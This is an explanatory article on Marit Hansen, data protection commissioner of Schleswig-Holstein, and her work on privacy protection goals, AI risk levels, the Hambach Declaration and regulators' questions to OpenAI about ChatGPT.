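# Marit Hansen's positions on AI and data protection as Schleswig-Holstein commissioner

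## Her office and her goals for system design

Marit Hansen is a German computer scientist who became data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, the country's northernmost state, in 2015. She earned her diploma in computer science in 1995 and served as deputy commissioner for seven years before taking office. Her training shows in her work on artificial intelligence, much of which concerns how to build systems that people can inspect and stop while they are running.

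The commissioner heads the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD), Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority in Kiel. Under state law, the state parliament, the Landtag, elects the commissioner for six years on the proposal of its party groups, and the Minister-President then makes the appointment. The Social Democrats, the Greens, the Pirates and the SSW, which represents the Danish and Frisian minorities, nominated Hansen in July 2015 (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz*, 2015). At the handover that September, Minister-President Torsten Albig called her predecessor, Thilo Weichert, Germany's best-known data protection advocate (Albig, *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert*, 2015). Five years later, the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats joined in nominating her again (Schleswig-Holsteinischer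 Landtag, *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz*, 2020).

Hansen's second term ran to September 2026. In the ULD's annual report on 2025, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026 des Unabhängigen Landeszentrums für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein* (2026), she asked parliament to fix a defect in the law before she left. If no successor is ready, a six-month transition begins, after which neither the outgoing commissioner nor the deputy may run the office. On 30 September 2026, ntv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026) named Ambrock as the intended successor, but the handover had not yet happened. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Landtag has elected Ambrock or whether Ambrock has taken over, so Hansen may still be running the ULD in the transition.

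### What the ULD can do

Anyone who thinks a public body or company in the state has mishandled their data can complain to the ULD. The office can also open audits on its own initiative, warn an organisation about planned data processing, reprimand it for breaking data protection law, order changes and impose fines. Organisations must report data breaches to the ULD, which also advises parliament and the ministries on draft laws.

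The ULD counted 2,276 written complaints in 2025, almost 40 per cent more than the year before, and 775 breach reports, up 29 per cent. Some complainants apparently now take advice from AI systems, and anyone can have a language model draft a whole complaint. The office passed 437 complaints on to other authorities and handled 1,839 itself, 1,498 of them against businesses and other private bodies. The sanctions look modest by comparison. The office issued 35 warnings, nine reprimands and five fines totalling a little over €280,000, but no orders to change or restrict processing. It also took part in 25 new legislative projects.

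Hansen's office opened only two audits without a prior complaint, down from 22 the year before, though many of the earlier ones were still running. The drop is relevant to AI because people whom a scoring program has put in the wrong group usually do not know it and so do not complain. An office that depends on complaints will therefore learn of such a program late.

The ULD cannot oversee some data processing. It may not examine how courts process data in their judicial work, and the separate bodies that should do so do not exist. When a complainant sued to make the ULD act in such a case, the state's administrative court held in June 2024 that the legislature would have to create that oversight. Federal authorities are responsible for telecommunications and certain other fields. European data protection law also places no direct duties on companies that make software but do not process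 the data themselves, which is known as the manufacturer gap.

Hansen put her name to the annual report and wrote its preface in the first person, including the blunt claim that data are power. Most of the rest uses "we" and gives the office's view, for which she was responsible as its head, though she did not necessarily draft the text. Her talks and articles are better evidence of her own views, with some allowance for co-authors. Papers of the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the conference of Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities, are weaker evidence, because a DSK resolution shows what the members could adopt together but not how far Hansen would have gone alone.

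### The law behind the goals

The EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, protects personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes a customer number if somebody can trace it back to a person. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data, called the controller, is responsible for compliance even when it bought the software from someone else. Under the principle of purpose limitation, the controller must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. For example, a shop that holds an address for delivery cannot simply use it to calculate a credit score.

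Two further duties apply before processing begins. Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means building safeguards into an operation from the start. Article 35 requires an impact assessment, which is a written risk analysis, wherever processing is likely to put people at high risk.

Hansen was uneasy early on about treating risks to the rights and freedoms of the people affected the way a business treats its own risks. Hansen (2015), in *Protection Goals for Privacy Auditing and Privacy Engineering*, a talk she gave in Stockholm that October, listed the four textbook responses to risk: avoid it, reduce it, share it with a contractor or insurer, or accept it and budget for it. She then asked about the violation of privacy as a basic right and warned that a risk-based approach "can be problematic". Her slides do not explain why, but the reason is probably that a firm may accept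 a risk of loss to itself, whereas if it accepts the risk that its database will expose a patient's diagnosis, the loss falls on the patient, who had no say.

### Six protection goals

Designers need another standard if a risk calculation is an unsafe guide. *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, Jensen and Rost, 2015) proposes six properties that a system should have. Security engineers had long worked with three of them, confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the other three are specific to privacy.

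| Goal | What must hold | Some of the means |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised parties cannot reach the data or the services that process them | Encryption, access control, splitting data among several holders |
| Integrity | Nobody can alter data or services without authority or without leaving a trace | Digital signatures, hash values, rules that require two people to act together |
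| Availability | Those who need the data and services always get them, in time and in a form they can understand and process | Backups, redundant components |
| Unlinkability | Nobody can join data across domains, each domain being held together by a common purpose and context | Collecting less, pseudonyms, separate databases, no shared identifiers |
| Transparency | People can understand and reconstruct all the processing at any time, including its legal and organisational setting | Logs, documentation, notices to users, breach notifications |
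| Intervenability | People can intervene in all processing, whether it is under way or only planned | Correction and erasure, help desks, a stop button, manual override of automated decisions, supervisory authorities |

Martin Rost and Andreas Pfitzmann, a computer scientist in Dresden, had worked out the privacy goals some years before this paper. *Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals*, by Rost and Bock, presents them alongside the principles of privacy by design. Hansen herself had written a paper with Pfitzmann that defined the field's vocabulary, including the term "unlinkability", and the interview *The terms of anonymity* draws on it. Practical experience also informed the goals. *Top 10 Mistakes in System Design from a Privacy Perspective* lists ten design problems from the daily work of a data protection authority, then proposes the same three additions.

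No system can fully satisfy all six goals, because they come in opposed pairs. Confidentiality and availability conflict because, at their limits, one gives nobody access and the other gives everybody access. Integrity requires data and processes to stay as the operator defined them, whereas intervenability lets the individual change them. The conflict between unlinkability and transparency is the awkward one for a data protection authority, because both are privacy goals. For example, to reconstruct who consulted a patient's file, a hospital must keep a log that links staff, patients and times, which is the kind of linked personal data that unlinkability is meant to prevent.

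Hansen and colleagues drew the pairs of goals as the three axes of a six-pointed star. A designer using the star must state where a system should sit on each axis, but the star includes no rule for choosing. Designers of a hospital system and a dating site will choose different positions, and both will need reasons from outside the scheme.

The Berlin researcher Jörg Pohle, in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2019), complained that politicians, lawyers and engineers all talk of building in privacy without saying which idea of privacy they mean, as if one could have "democracy by design" without choosing between direct and representative democracy. This criticism is only partly fair to Hansen, because her goals have definitions and an auditor can at least check whether a log exists or a stop button works. But Pohle has a point about the trade-off between transparency and unlinkability,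 since how much of one to give up for the other depends on what one thinks privacy is for. Porcedda (2018), in *‘Privacy by Design’ in EU Law*, adds that legal scholars see limits in the applicable law itself. The vocabulary has lasted nonetheless, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gave transparency and intervenability a chapter in its *Data Protection Engineering* (2022).

### An automated loan refusal

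In *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, a talk given in Hamburg on 26 May 2015, Hansen (2015) listed worse credit conditions among the possible consequences for people when companies collect and enrich their data, and asked how individuals could intervene. A closely related case, which she did not work through, is a bank's software rejecting a loan application that no employee has looked at. European law at the time already barred purely automated decisions of this sort unless there were safeguards, such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. Article 22 GDPR retains this rule.

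Transparency requires the system to keep a record detailed enough to reconstruct the refusal, showing which data went in, where they came from, which version of the scoring model ran and what threshold applied. The loan officer must be able to understand that record and explain to the applicant in plain language what counted against her. Because the definition of transparency also covers the legal and organisational setting, the ULD, as supervisor, would want to see the bank's legal basis, its contract with whoever supplied the score, and the impact assessment as well.

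Intervenability is the ability to act on what the record shows. The system must accept a corrected entry, recalculate the score and let a person overrule it. Someone at the bank must have the authority and time to do so, because an employee who may only repeat the score can't help the applicant. The supervisor must also be able to halt the scoring, so in practice the bank needs another way to decide on loans.

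Even a bank that did all this might not solve the applicant's problem, because the wrong entry may sit with a credit agency two steps up the chain. The bank would then correct its copy and receive the error again with the next query. Hansen recognized this difficulty, noting that different parties with different responsibilities can act at each step. She also pointed out that a person who goes to a court or an authority needs proof of the point at issue, and she considered it an engineering task to provide everyone involved with evidence.

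Hansen grouped the override with hospitals' "break-glass" procedures, in which a doctor can open a normally closed file in an emergency and the system logs the access. These procedures are meant for exceptions, so an override helps an applicant who protests, but the model keeps refusing people who do not. Transparency is also limited, because even a complete log may not contain a reason for the decision. If the score came from thousands of weights in a statistical model, the bank can reproduce the refusal exactly but still be unable to explain why this applicant should have been refused.

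Neither goal covers whether the criterion was fair. A bank could explain its score perfectly, correct every error on request and still turn down most applicants from one part of town. Objecting to that requires a standard of equal treatment, which none of the six goals contains.

In the Hamburg talk, Hansen gave several reasons why intervenability was not prominent in the literature on privacy engineering. It is hard to formalise and measure, and engineers often cannot achieve it within the IT system alone. It also needs a running system with clear responsibilities, which a research prototype does not have, and researchers had proposed far fewer techniques for it than for data minimisation. Her example was a home for people who need care, fitted with cameras and bed sensors that call for help after a fall. An off switch would be easy to build, but the residents cannot switch the sensors off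 because somebody would then be liable for any fall that went undetected.

### The Kiel talk of May 2018

Hansen extended these goals to AI in a talk in Kiel on 31 May 2018, six days after the GDPR began to apply. The talk was titled *Smartes Design für KI mit Datenschutz* ("Smart design for AI with data protection") (Hansen, 2018). Her slides consist of keywords, pictures and links, so they show the order of her thoughts more clearly than her arguments for them.

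She began with *Beherrschbarkeit*, controllability, and illustrated it with the stability of bridges and with predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Her point was presumably that police software should meet the same standard as a bridge, which nobody opens to traffic before an engineer can say what load it will bear.

Next she raised the training of self-learning algorithms as an open question and linked to two examples. One was a 2015 post by the software developer Jacky Alciné, which showed that Google's photo service had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. The other was a newspaper article on bias in COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She also asked what rules should apply to AI bots and linked to an article on making AI sound more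 human.

Hansen used only the three privacy goals from the 2015 scheme: unlinkability, transparency and intervenability. She described smart design as implementing these goals to control the risk to people's rights and freedoms, and being able to prove compliance. For Schleswig-Holstein, she recommended starting from data protection, with an impact assessment.

The goals address these cases less well than the slides suggest. The photo labels and the COMPAS score are failures of accuracy and equal treatment, and the loan example has already shown that a system can meet both transparency and intervenability and still treat a group of people badly. The goals would have given people a way to discover the fault and contest its effects, which is valuable to a defendant but only helps after the score exists. The GDPR is also a poor match, because police forecasts and criminal sentencing fall largely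 outside it, under a separate EU directive with comparable duties on design and impact assessment.

According to the talk, the controller is responsible for acting, while manufacturers are responsible only indirectly and should avoid undesirable developments. This division is awkward for a system that learns from data, because the company that chooses the training data determines much of how the system will behave. The police force or bank that buys the system is then responsible for the result, often without being able to inspect how it was produced.

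## The Data Ethics Commission and the Hambach Declaration, 2018–2019

In the eighteen months after the Kiel talk, Hansen had a part in three joint texts on AI. She was one of sixteen members of the federal government's Data Ethics Commission, which delivered its opinion in October 2019. She also headed one of the authorities in the DSK, which adopted the Hambach Declaration in April 2019 and a technical paper that November. The commission's members approved their opinion jointly and the DSK papers name no authors, so her own views are easier to identify in an article she wrote about the commission for computer scientists.

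### A commission with one year to report

The coalition agreement that the Christian Democrats, their Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats concluded in early 2018 promised a data ethics commission that would, within a year, propose a framework for policy on data, algorithms, artificial intelligence and digital innovation. The government set it up on 18 July 2018 and gave it questions under three headings: algorithmic decision-making, AI, and data. The Data Ethics Commission (2019) used two headings instead, data and algorithmic systems, because its members regarded AI as one variety of algorithmic system, with much the same ethical and legal problems as the rest. This division is sensible for someone refused a bank loan, since a points table that an employee drew up by hand can be as unfair to her as a neural network.

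Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist in Cologne, led the Data Ethics Commission. The Federation of German Industries, the consumer federation vzbv and the federal data protection commissioner held institutional seats and could send substitutes. The government appointed the other members, including Hansen, as individuals.

Hansen described the commission's work in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article for FIfF-Kommunikation, the journal of a German association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility. Few members had solid training in ethics. Lawyers were the largest group, and far fewer members worked mainly with information technology. She thought this mattered because disciplines attach different meanings to the same words, and a mixed group needs time at the start to notice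 this, which a one-year deadline hardly allows. The members agreed quickly on abstract principles but found they still had much to argue out when they went into detail. Concrete scenarios helped. They met for at least two days a month, unpaid, and on 23 October 2019 handed over 240 pages with 75 recommendations, all adopted by consensus.

Hansen therefore accepted even a recommendation that affected her own office. If Germany's data protection authorities failed to coordinate better, the commission wanted the government to consider moving the supervision of businesses to a federal authority and leaving the states only the public sector. The ULD would then no longer have handled most of the complaints it received. Her agreement does not show that she liked the idea, since the recommendation was conditional and members of such bodies often accept wording they dislike in exchange for wording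 they want.

### Five levels of risk

The commission wanted the rules for an algorithmic system to depend on its "criticality", meaning how likely it is to do harm and how severe that harm would be. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society. Likelihood depends partly on how large a role the algorithm plays in the decision and whether anyone can reverse the effects. Whether the state or a company runs the system can also matter, as can the company's market power.

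The assessment covers the whole arrangement around the algorithm, including the training data and the people who use the results. Hansen explained this with the example of a spam filter. Many people don't understand how their spam filter works, but they can still use it safely if it moves suspect mail to a folder they check regularly.

The commission left the criteria for sorting actual systems to the legislature. The examples that follow illustrate the levels and are not the commission's own classifications.

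- **Level 1, no or negligible potential for harm.** Hansen's filter, with its folder, plausibly belongs here. The operator has no special duties beyond the quality requirements that apply to any product.
- **Level 2, some potential for harm.** Suppose a benefits office sets the same filter to delete suspect mail unread, so that a claimant's letter can vanish. The operator would have to disclose that it uses the system and publish a risk assessment, and supervisors could demand information and carry out checks afterwards.
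- **Level 3, regular or significant potential for harm.** Software that ranks job applicants is a fair example. Here the commission thought that a licensing procedure might be justified before anyone uses the system.
- **Level 4, serious potential for harm.** Software that sets the dose of a medicine could kill a patient. Operators might have to publish the factors in the calculation, their weights, the data and the model, and give supervisors a live connection through which to watch the system at all times.
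- **Level 5, untenable potential for harm.** The legislature should ban such systems wholly or in part. A system for monitoring everything a person does would be a candidate, because the commission held that total digital surveillance violates human dignity.

The commission asked for an EU regulation built on this scheme. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which also regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans certain practices, imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure of chatbots and some artificial content, and leaves most other systems almost free of specific duties. This outline matches the commission's pyramid, which left systems at the bottom free and prohibited those at the top. The commission also wanted people to be told when they are dealing with a machine, at every risk level, wherever confusion could be ethically problematic.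 The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

The AI Act differs considerably from the commission's proposals. It applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, which excludes a bank's handwritten points table. The commission would have covered such tables as well as AI. The Act has one high-risk class where the commission had two levels, and it assigns systems to that class largely by listing products and uses. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the maker assesses its own system and needs no licence from an authority. The Act also does not give supervisors a live connection to systems.

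Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department, sat on Germany's Data Ethics Commission, so at least one EU official knew the scheme well. But neither his membership nor the fact that the scheme came first is evidence that the AI Act took its risk classes from the five levels.

### What Hansen told computer scientists

Much of Hansen's article reports the commission's opinion in its own terms. Her judgement shows mainly in her choice to pick out the recommendations that create work for people who design, test or teach computing. She did not claim to have written any of them.

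She began with data uses that the commission considered ethically indefensible, including total surveillance, profiling that violates a person's integrity, and "dark patterns", interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The commission also wanted developers to work on methods and standards for anonymising and pseudonymising data, and Hansen noted that it had included synthetic data, which imitate real records. It saw promise in tools and trustee services that let people manage their data and consents, provided they were practical, robust and lawful. It also wanted messaging services and social networks to be required to work with one another, without giving central providers full control. Hansen pointed out that this would go beyond the right to data portability in the GDPR.

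For algorithmic systems, she stressed records and tests. The law should specify how operators document their data sets and models so that an inspector can follow what happened, and operators of sensitive software that could do lasting damage might also have to log its program runs. Operators should guarantee a minimum of technical and mathematical quality, and auditors need agreed statistical standards for testing it. A national centre of competence would help the authorities responsible for particular sectors. These points in the opinion come closest to her older concern with systems that supervisors can reconstruct and check.

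Hansen also passed on demands about training and everyday practice. Students of computer science, software development and data science should take basic courses in ethics and law, and practitioners should be able to study statistics, methodology and the philosophy of science. Anyone who develops a digital product or decides about one should consider the ethical and legal questions early. Shared libraries of documented open-source components could make this easier. She repeated the commission's warning that someone might use technical standardisation to plant security holes or back doors.

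Hansen wrote that specific proposals need experts from several disciplines to take part in lawmaking, and she regretted that this was not yet routine in digital matters. She invited computer scientists to criticise the recommendations and develop them further. She praised her colleagues' willingness to listen and acknowledged that many of them, like her, had been relieved when the exhausting work ended.

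### The Hambach Declaration

Six months before the commission reported, the DSK met at Hambach Castle in Rhineland-Palatinate, chaired by that state's commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann. The members chose the castle because it was a historic site of the struggle for freedom, according to the DSK's *Datenschützer beschließen Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019). On 3 April they adopted the *Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), which derived seven requirements for AI from existing data protection law. They wanted humans, not machines, to make the final decisions about humans.

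One of the DSK's examples, a warning about bias, was software that a company had used to try to assess job applications without human prejudice. The company had hired mostly men and trained the software on their successful applications. The software then rated women much lower, although sex was not a criterion and it had no information about applicants' sex. The last column of the table applies all seven requirements to the same software.

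| Requirement | Legal basis given by the DSK | Meaning for the applicant software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI must not turn people into objects | Human dignity, in Article 1 of both the German constitution and the EU Charter; Article 22 GDPR, or else the principles in Article 5 | A person makes the hiring decision. A rejected applicant can ask for human intervention, state her case and contest the result |
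| 2. AI may serve only constitutionally legitimate purposes and must respect purpose limitation | Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) GDPR | The employer may train the software on old applications only if this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them |
| 3. AI must be transparent, comprehensible and explainable | Articles 5(1)(a), 5(2) and 12 GDPR | Applicants can find out how the software arrives at a ranking as well as where it placed them |
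| 4. AI must avoid discrimination | GDPR rules on fair processing, legitimate purposes and appropriateness | The employer looks for hidden bias before using the software and keeps looking afterwards |
| 5. Data minimisation applies to AI | Article 5(1)(c) GDPR | The software uses only the personal data needed for the selection, and the employer trains it on anonymous data if these suffice |
| 6. AI needs someone responsible | Articles 5, 12 onwards, 32 and 35 GDPR | The employer answers for the processing, protects the software from manipulation and will usually need an impact assessment |
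| 7. AI needs technical and organisational standards | Articles 24 and 25 GDPR | The employer might replace names with codes. It cannot claim that applicants are pseudonymous merely because there are thousands of them |

The requirements on discrimination and data minimisation conflict. The software in the example was not given applicants' sex, which seems like good data protection, but it still marked women down, presumably through details that correlate with sex. To detect this, someone has to compare men's and women's scores, which requires the information the employer left out. The declaration contains no rule for such conflicts. One solution would be to keep that information in a separate file that auditors can open but recruiters cannot.

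The rule against treating people as objects also has a gap, because Article 22 restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. A recruiter who reads only the top twenty of 2,000 ranked applications has formally made a decision, although the software has in effect rejected everyone else. The Data Ethics Commission called this an "algorithm-driven" decision, meaning that the output leaves the human little real choice. In an "algorithm-based" decision, a person draws on calculated information, and an "algorithm-determined" decision takes effect automatically. The commission recommended protecting people affected by all three kinds and wanted to replace the prohibition in Article 22 with a more flexible, risk-based framework.

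In April the DSK, to which Hansen belonged, relied on Article 22 in explaining existing law. In October the commission, of which she was also a member, proposed rewriting the article. The two positions are consistent because the commission was recommending new law.

### Measures for each phase

The DSK had admitted at Hambach that no special technical standards for lawful AI existed yet. On 6 November 2019 it tried to fill part of this gap with a position paper recommending measures for machine-learning systems (DSK, 2019). The paper covers six phases of a system, which the applicant software can again illustrate.

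During design, the employer defines the purpose as narrowly as possible, identifies which results would count as correct and which distinctions the law forbids, and writes down a hypothesis about how the inputs should affect the score. It must also justify its choice of method. If a regression model or a decision tree would do equally well, the employer should prefer it to a neural network because it is easier to follow. The DSK likewise preferred fully predictable systems to less predictable ones of similar performance. An employer could still choose a less predictable system if it weighed the risks and showed with figures that the system performed better.

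The employer then refines the raw data into training data. It records where the old applications came from and the legal basis for holding them. It reduces them to a few characteristics whose meaning it understands, anonymizes them unless it needs the link to a person, and corrects or deletes entries that are wrong or plainly discriminatory. Removing the "sex" column is not enough, since first names, body weight or purchases can indicate a person's sex.

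In training, the employer keeps separate sets of data for teaching the software, measuring its error rates and running a final test. Otherwise it would be testing the software on cases already used in training. It also checks that the software's purpose fits the one the data were prepared for, and prevents unauthorised people from tampering with the software or the data.

Validation should reveal the bias against women. The DSK recommended black-box tests, in which the tester feeds in synthetic cases and observes how each input changes the output. The employer could submit two invented applications that differ only in the first name and compare the scores. Such tests work with any machine learning method because the tester doesn't need to understand how the model works internally. The employer should also document the error rate and reconsider whether a more explainable method would work.

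Once the software is in use, it may prepare but not make decisions that carry high risks for people. It has to wait until a person approves or rejects the result, and the employer logs who did so and when. Someone must be able to stop the software or switch to a substitute. Applicants should be told how to contest a decision and, where possible, whether they narrowly missed the threshold. In the feedback phase, the employer anonymizes new data where possible before using them for further training, and uses successful challenges to improve the system. Regular tests remain necessary because a system that keeps learning can suddenly lose abilities.

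The DSK arranged all this by seven goals: the six in the scheme of Hansen, Jensen and Rost, plus data minimisation. This is the closest a joint text comes to Hansen's earlier work, but others had helped develop the scheme's vocabulary, so the resemblance does not prove that she drafted the paper. According to Heuking's *Update Data Protection No. 214* (2025), the DSK's guidance of June 2025 uses the same seven goals and again follows the life cycle.

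The measures were recommendations, and the employer would struggle to carry out some of them alone. The DSK expected manufacturers in particular to explain how their components work, although the GDPR does not directly bind manufacturers.

### The case against over-regulation

Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, objected to the commission's opinion on the day it appeared, welcoming the debate on data ethics but warning against a rage for regulation (Bitkom 2019). It set out its case the following April in *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020). Bitkom argued that an algorithm's danger depends on where and how people use it. The commission had said this too, according to Bitkom, but had then defined risk so broadly that even the algorithm in a drinks machine had a potential for harm. Bitkom warned that the result would be bureaucracy that helped nobody and worked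 against the government's aim of promoting AI. It also said the commission had neglected AI's benefits.

The drinks machine is a poor example because a system with negligible potential for harm belongs in Level 1, where the commission wanted no special measures. Bitkom has a better case against Level 2, because "some potential for harm" could describe a great deal of ordinary software, which operators would have to label and publish a risk assessment for. The burden would depend on where the legislature drew the line, which the commission had left open. Industry did not oppose the opinion as a bloc, since Dieter Kempf, the president of the Federation of German Industries, was a member of the commission that adopted it by consensus.

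The consumer federation vzbv, also represented on the commission, pressed for the recommendations to become law. In *Nachvollziehbarkeit herstellen* (2019), it insisted that developers and operators must understand their systems and be able to explain them. That demand and the DSK's requirements are hard to meet because machine learning generally improves with more data, and some of its most powerful methods are the hardest to explain. The legal scholar Boris Paal, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law*, wrote of AI's enormous "appetite for data".

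In *Empfehlungen für eine datenschutzkonforme Gestaltung von KI-Systemen* (2019), the DSK answered briefly that AI and data protection are not necessarily opposites and that modern data protection does not prevent the new uses. This is more an assurance than an argument. The position paper gives a better reply on data. In it, the DSK conceded that one-sided minimisation can damage a model, and asked developers to estimate in advance how much data they need for an acceptable error rate instead of collecting whatever they can. This is workable for an employer with a dozen characteristics per applicant, but much harder for a system that learns from free text, where nobody can list the relevant characteristics beforehand.

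The DSK conceded more on explanation. It acknowledged that methods for making complex models intelligible were still being researched, and suggested approximating such a model with a simpler one. Where this fails, the developer should at least demonstrate that the system is stable, explain why it has no meaningful intermediate results, and examine its behaviour with black-box tests. A rejected applicant could then learn how the software treats women in general, but not why it ranked her below the person hired.

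## Language models and guidance for organisations, 2023–2025

The DSK's 2019 recommendations suited software with one purpose and a short list of inputs, such as a program that ranks job applicants. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that anyone could use for almost any task involving text. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. German companies and public bodies soon wanted to use ChatGPT, and the data protection authorities needed to find out how it handled personal data before they could advise on its use.

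### The questions to OpenAI

The Italian data protection authority acted first, forbidding OpenAI to process Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. In Germany, the states were responsible for this oversight, according to TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release from the Thuringian authority. An international company usually deals mainly with the authority of the EU country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment in the EU, so every EU data protection authority had jurisdiction, including those of the German states. In her Oslo keynote of 11 August, *AI and Data Protection*, Hansen (2023) recommended joint questionnaires for such cases.

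In spring 2023, the DSK's AI task force drew up just over 40 questions for OpenAI, covering the legal grounds for processing, the rights of the people affected, the protection of children and transfers of data, among other things. The ULD published the list on 19 April (DataGuidance, *Schleswig-Holstein*, 2023). Hansen told the news agency AFP that the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out an impact assessment and whether "the data protection risks are under control" (AFP, *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*, 2023). The authorities expected a reply by 11 June.

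Schleswig-Holstein chaired the DSK in 2023, as it does about once every 17 years, so Hansen represented the conference in public. Bremen was due to chair it in 2024, but its commissioner was no longer available from the end of January, and the DSK asked Hansen to step in again. She handed over to Hesse in mid-May after a total of 15½ months, the longest the ULD has chaired the conference (ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2025)).

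OpenAI replied in the summer. According to the ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024), the answers were not enough for a legal assessment but helped the authorities ask more searching questions. Rhineland-Palatinate's commissioner issued the second list, of 79 questions, in October (IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023)). It concentrated on especially sensitive data, such as health and religion, and on how people could exercise their rights. The authorities also hoped to learn what OpenAI did during training, because that is when a developer decides whether personal data go into the model.

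The inquiry has no known outcome. The task force was still examining ChatGPT in May 2024. The ULD's annual reports on 2024 and 2025 have no section on the case. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Investigation of Data Protection Authority of Schleswig-Holstein* (2023) still lists it as "under deliberation", which is weak evidence that anyone is working on it. A change of responsibility may explain the lack of a reported outcome. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2023) pointed out that the German authorities had jurisdiction only while OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, and OpenAI later made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users.

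### Why language models fit the GDPR badly

Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. A developer who copies text from the public web cannot ask everybody mentioned in it for consent, so the most likely basis is Article 6(1)(f) GDPR, which permits processing for a legitimate interest unless the interests of the people affected outweigh it. Hansen asked in Oslo whether developers would always rely on this provision. It gives people a right to object, but she doubted that such an opt-out was "an option in practice". People can object only if they know that a developer has their data, and the developer must then be able to find that data. Website operators can tell crawlers to stay away, but the people described on a page often don't run the site.

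The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but a language model produces likely text whether or not it is true. Hansen told her audience that such a model is not a knowledge base and that it is "unreliable by design" for many of the uses under discussion. Her slides included an article about a law professor whom ChatGPT had named in a harassment scandal that never happened. The ULD observed that arguing with a chatbot does not reliably help, because it may repeat the false statement and add further inventions, or apologise and assert the opposite, which may also be false. The office's rule of thumb was that the harder it is for the recipient to check an answer, the more accurate the system must be. Its examples included questions about administrative procedures and deadlines. It wanted developers to have a chatbot report, when unsure, that it cannot answer.

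Correcting or deleting what a model has learned is harder still. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, each of which contributes to many different answers, so an official can't look up a wrong entry and change it as in a database. Hansen doubted all the available remedies. OpenAI had a form for requesting removal, but its effects were unclear. "Unlearning", which means altering a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, was still a research topic. Filters can block unwanted output, and she gave a public list of obscene words as an example. They are a crude way to protect a person, since a filter on a name also affects everybody else who has it.

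Hansen compared this with Google's autocomplete function. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google must remove suggestions that violate a person's rights once it knows about them. The ruling is a workable precedent for blocking output after a complaint, but blocking output does not remove the underlying data.

These difficulties affect two of the goals Hansen had promoted since 2015, transparency and intervenability. In its 2024 report, the ULD said that operators can guarantee neither transparency nor rights such as deletion, because it is mostly unclear how AI systems work. It called for a close examination of each case, repeated as the systems change, and recommended starting with uses that involve no personal data. It did not rule out all use with personal data, although that would follow from a strict reading of its argument.

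Besides chatbots, Hansen's Oslo talk covered a "gender penalty" in software that looks for welfare fraud, and SyRI, a Dutch system for flagging possible fraud that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020. She asked who should be able to examine the risk model and suggested that the impact assessment might give the people affected a part in this. She contrasted the immediate effects of automated decisions with remedies that come too late. She also wanted data protection authorities to investigate jointly with those responsible for young people, copyright, competition and consumers. On her last slide, she asked how to achieve "that those who ignore the law are better off", evidently meaning "are not better off".

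A month later, on 11 September 2023, she spoke in Kiel about conflicts between fundamental rights, which she compared to colliding continental plates. In *Die Plattentektonik der Grundrechte für die digitale Gesellschaft*, Hansen (2023) took up the conflict between detecting bias and limiting the use of sensitive data, which the Hambach Declaration had left unsolved. She did not solve it either, but she concluded that data protection alone does not guarantee fair or lawful results. She also considered widening the impact assessment to cover all fundamental rights, as the European Parliament then proposed for high-risk AI. In Oslo she had listed "fairness by design" and asked who defines it, and by 2023 she was openly looking beyond her six goals for a standard of fairness.

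### The guidance of May 2024 and a town's chatbot

On 6 May 2024 the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) published *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), a checklist for organisations that want to use AI. The task force drafted it under Rhineland-Palatinate's commissioner (DSK, *Künstliche Intelligenz datenschutzkonform einsetzen*, 2024), although the ULD still held the chair. Hansen may not have agreed with all of it. In *Digitale Transformation*, a talk in Berlin that January, Hansen (2024) quoted the DSK's rules of procedure, under which members seek agreement and should accept the majority's decision if they fail to reach it.

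The Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Zulässigkeit des Einsatzes von textbasierten Dialogsystemen unter Nutzung maschinellen Lernens* (2023) recommended clearing ChatGPT for the state administration as an assistance system, subject to conditions. A town office that wants a chatbot to draft letters to residents still has to make its own assessment, because the town is a data controller in its own right.

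#### Choosing a system

The town begins by writing down what the chatbot is for. "Helping with correspondence" is too vague because it does not show which data the chatbot needs. "Drafting replies to enquiries about waste charges" is specific enough, provided that this is one of the town's legal tasks. Next, the town considers whether it can use the chatbot without personal data. A standard letter about collection days contains none, but the DSK also counts the data generated when staff log in, so drafting the letter can still involve personal data.

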